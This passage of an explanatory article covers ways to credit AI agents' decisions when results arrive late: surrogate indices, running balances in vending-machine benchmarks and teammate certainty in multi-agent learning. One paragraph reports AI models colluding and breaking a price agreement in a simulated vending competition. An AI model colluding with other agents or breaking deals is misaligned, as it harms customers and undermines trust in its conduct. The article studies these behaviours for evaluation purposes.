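|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The program's effect faded over time, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. The index accounted for the fading, and its estimate after six quarters was close to the true effect.

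The method depends on the *surrogacy* assumption, which means that once we know the early measures and prior characteristics, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the result. One way to break it is an effect that bypasses the early measures. Suppose each extra sale in a shop's first week has usually meant five extra sales over the year. A shop agent offers a discount that brings in 10 extra sales in the first week, so the index predicts 50 over the year. But many customers only bought sooner than they would have otherwise, which costs the shop 45 sales in later months. The true effect is

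5 × 10 − 45 = 5.

If the later loss were 60, the true effect would be −10 and the index would have the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same "surrogate paradox" in online services, where a change can increase short-term engagement but reduce the number of users who stay. It also warns that hidden factors can cause errors even when the whole effect goes through the early measures. For example, if busy locations have higher first-week and yearly sales, past data will exaggerate how much an extra early sale is worth.

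Using more early measures can make a substitute for the final result more accurate. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advertisement predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who don't want the product, so an index based only on clicks would overestimate its effect on purchases. Including the time people spend on the website reduces the error.

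The data sets that the method uses can't show whether its assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run result. Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions only because they had the hidden data. After they accounted for one quarter of early measures, the program still raised employment by 5.2 points, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the remaining effect was 0.4 points and could have been chance. The method also assumes that the early measures predict the same result in both groups. This assumption failed slightly, as people in Riverside had employment rates about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data would have shown only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

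In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated this kind of test on nine trials in poorer countries, with results measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measures missed some of what the treatments did. They found no sign that the error depended on how well the index predicted individual results. A model can therefore predict well who will do well and still misestimate how much an action helped.

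For AI agents, the index replaces the final result, but measuring an action's contribution still requires a comparison. An owner who wants to know what a freezer contributed needs many similar shops with and without one, or many continuations from just before the purchase. The index also gives only an average effect for that kind of purchase, so the freezer in a particular shop may have contributed more or less than the average.

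### A running balance

A shop's bank balance can be checked every day without a forecast. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine over a long period. In the second version, the agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and must handle failed deliveries, refund demands and suppliers that act against its interests. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

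Andon Labs, the company that runs the benchmark, has also tested models against each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year without competitors, though the two settings are too different for a direct comparison. In a related test, *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules.

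A step can be credited with the change in the cash balance. These changes add up to the total gain, but the money often arrives long after the decision that earned it. Suppose an agent orders 100 drinks for $1 each and later sells them for $2 each. How the $100 profit is divided among the steps depends on how one values the unsold drinks.

| Value of an unsold drink | Credit for the order | Credit at the time of sale | Total |
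|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cash only) | −$100 | +$200 | +$100 |
| What it cost ($1) | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| What it will sell for ($2) | +$100 | $0 | +$100 |

If only cash is counted, ordering stock looks like a mistake and waiting for customers looks like the agent's best decision. The last row credits the order more sensibly, but it relies on a forecast that the drinks will sell. A running balance therefore avoids forecasts only when it isn't used to work out which decision earned the money.

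The original *Vending-Bench* paper uses the record of a run to examine how it collapsed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent emails complaining that they were unauthorized. The record alone can't show whether the failed attempt to stock the machine decided the outcome.

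Researchers could restart a simulated business from just before a particular decision and compare the resulting balances, but no published study appears to have done this with Vending-Bench. No such comparison appears to exist for the competition either, where GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The final balances don't show whether breaking the agreement made it any money.

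### Effects on teammates

In a team, an action may matter mainly because of how it affects what others do next. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to assign credit without a reward or an estimate of the chance of success. Its measure, the *Intended Cooperation Value*, requires only the probabilities the agents give to their possible actions.

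In their example, two players must both reach a target, and a lock blocks the second player's best route. The first player steps on a key and opens it. The second player is now more likely to take that route, so the first player gets credit for making the teammate more certain. For a player with |A| possible actions, certainty is

log₂ |A| − H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

H is the *entropy* of the policy, which is zero when the player is sure to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the second player has four possible moves and, before the lock opens, is equally likely to choose either of two of them. H is then 1, so certainty is 2 − 1 = 1. If the player is sure of the move once the lock opens, H is 0 and certainty is 2, so opening the lock gets a credit of 1.

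Players in these games choose their moves at the same time. To separate their effects, Selmonaj and colleagues apply the moves one by one and average over the possible orders, much as the Shapley value does. A player gets credit for opening the lock even if the teammate had already chosen another route for that turn, which is why the name includes "intended". Another version of the measure gives credit for increasing agreement. It puts each player in the other's position and checks whether they would act alike.

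Earlier research on helpful behavior rewarded agents for giving others more options. Selmonaj and colleagues argue that extra options can be useless. If the key had opened a lock that led nowhere, the teammate would have had more possible moves but been no closer to the target.

Certainty has a similar weakness. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain what to do as predators approached, probably because it had to flee, but its prospects got worse. The predators tended to benefit their teammates by keeping their options open, which reduced certainty. In simulated football, changes in certainty often, but not always, accompanied changes in the estimated value of the position.

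The same could happen in a team of coding agents. If one agent wrongly persuades another that a bug is in a particular file, the second agent becomes more certain but less likely to succeed. Certainty is also harder to measure for agents that write free text, because they have no short list of possible actions.

### What each substitute needs, and how to check it

| Substitute | What someone must know beforehand | How to check it later |
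|---|---|---|
| Events in a short window | How far ahead effects reach, plus many past records of the event | Compare the credits with effects on the final result, such as points won |
| Progress points | Which steps count as progress | See whether earning more points led to more successes |
| Surrogate index | How early measures related to the long-run result in past cases, and that they capture the whole effect | Compare the predicted effect with the actual long-run effect |
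| Running balance | How to value stock, equipment and debts | Replace those values with what the items eventually earned or cost |
| Certainty of teammates | Every agent's action probabilities | See whether actions that raised certainty also raised the success rate |

Of the studies described here, only those on the surrogate index compared their credits with long-run effects measured in randomized experiments. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) made a similar check in a business, comparing the effect predicted by the index with the actual effect in 18 months of revenue data. From the second month onwards, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the actual effect.

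Later results alone may not be enough for such a check. If a shop agent buys freezers only in busy locations, shops with freezers will earn more even if the freezers contribute nothing. An owner who wants to check the credits later therefore has to prepare when the agent makes its decisions. In a simulation, this means saving a copy of the business before each important decision. With real shops, the owner could decide some of the purchases that look like close calls at random and record which ones. A year later, the difference in profit among these shops between those that bought a freezer and those that didn't would show the freezers' average contribution over that year, at least for close decisions.
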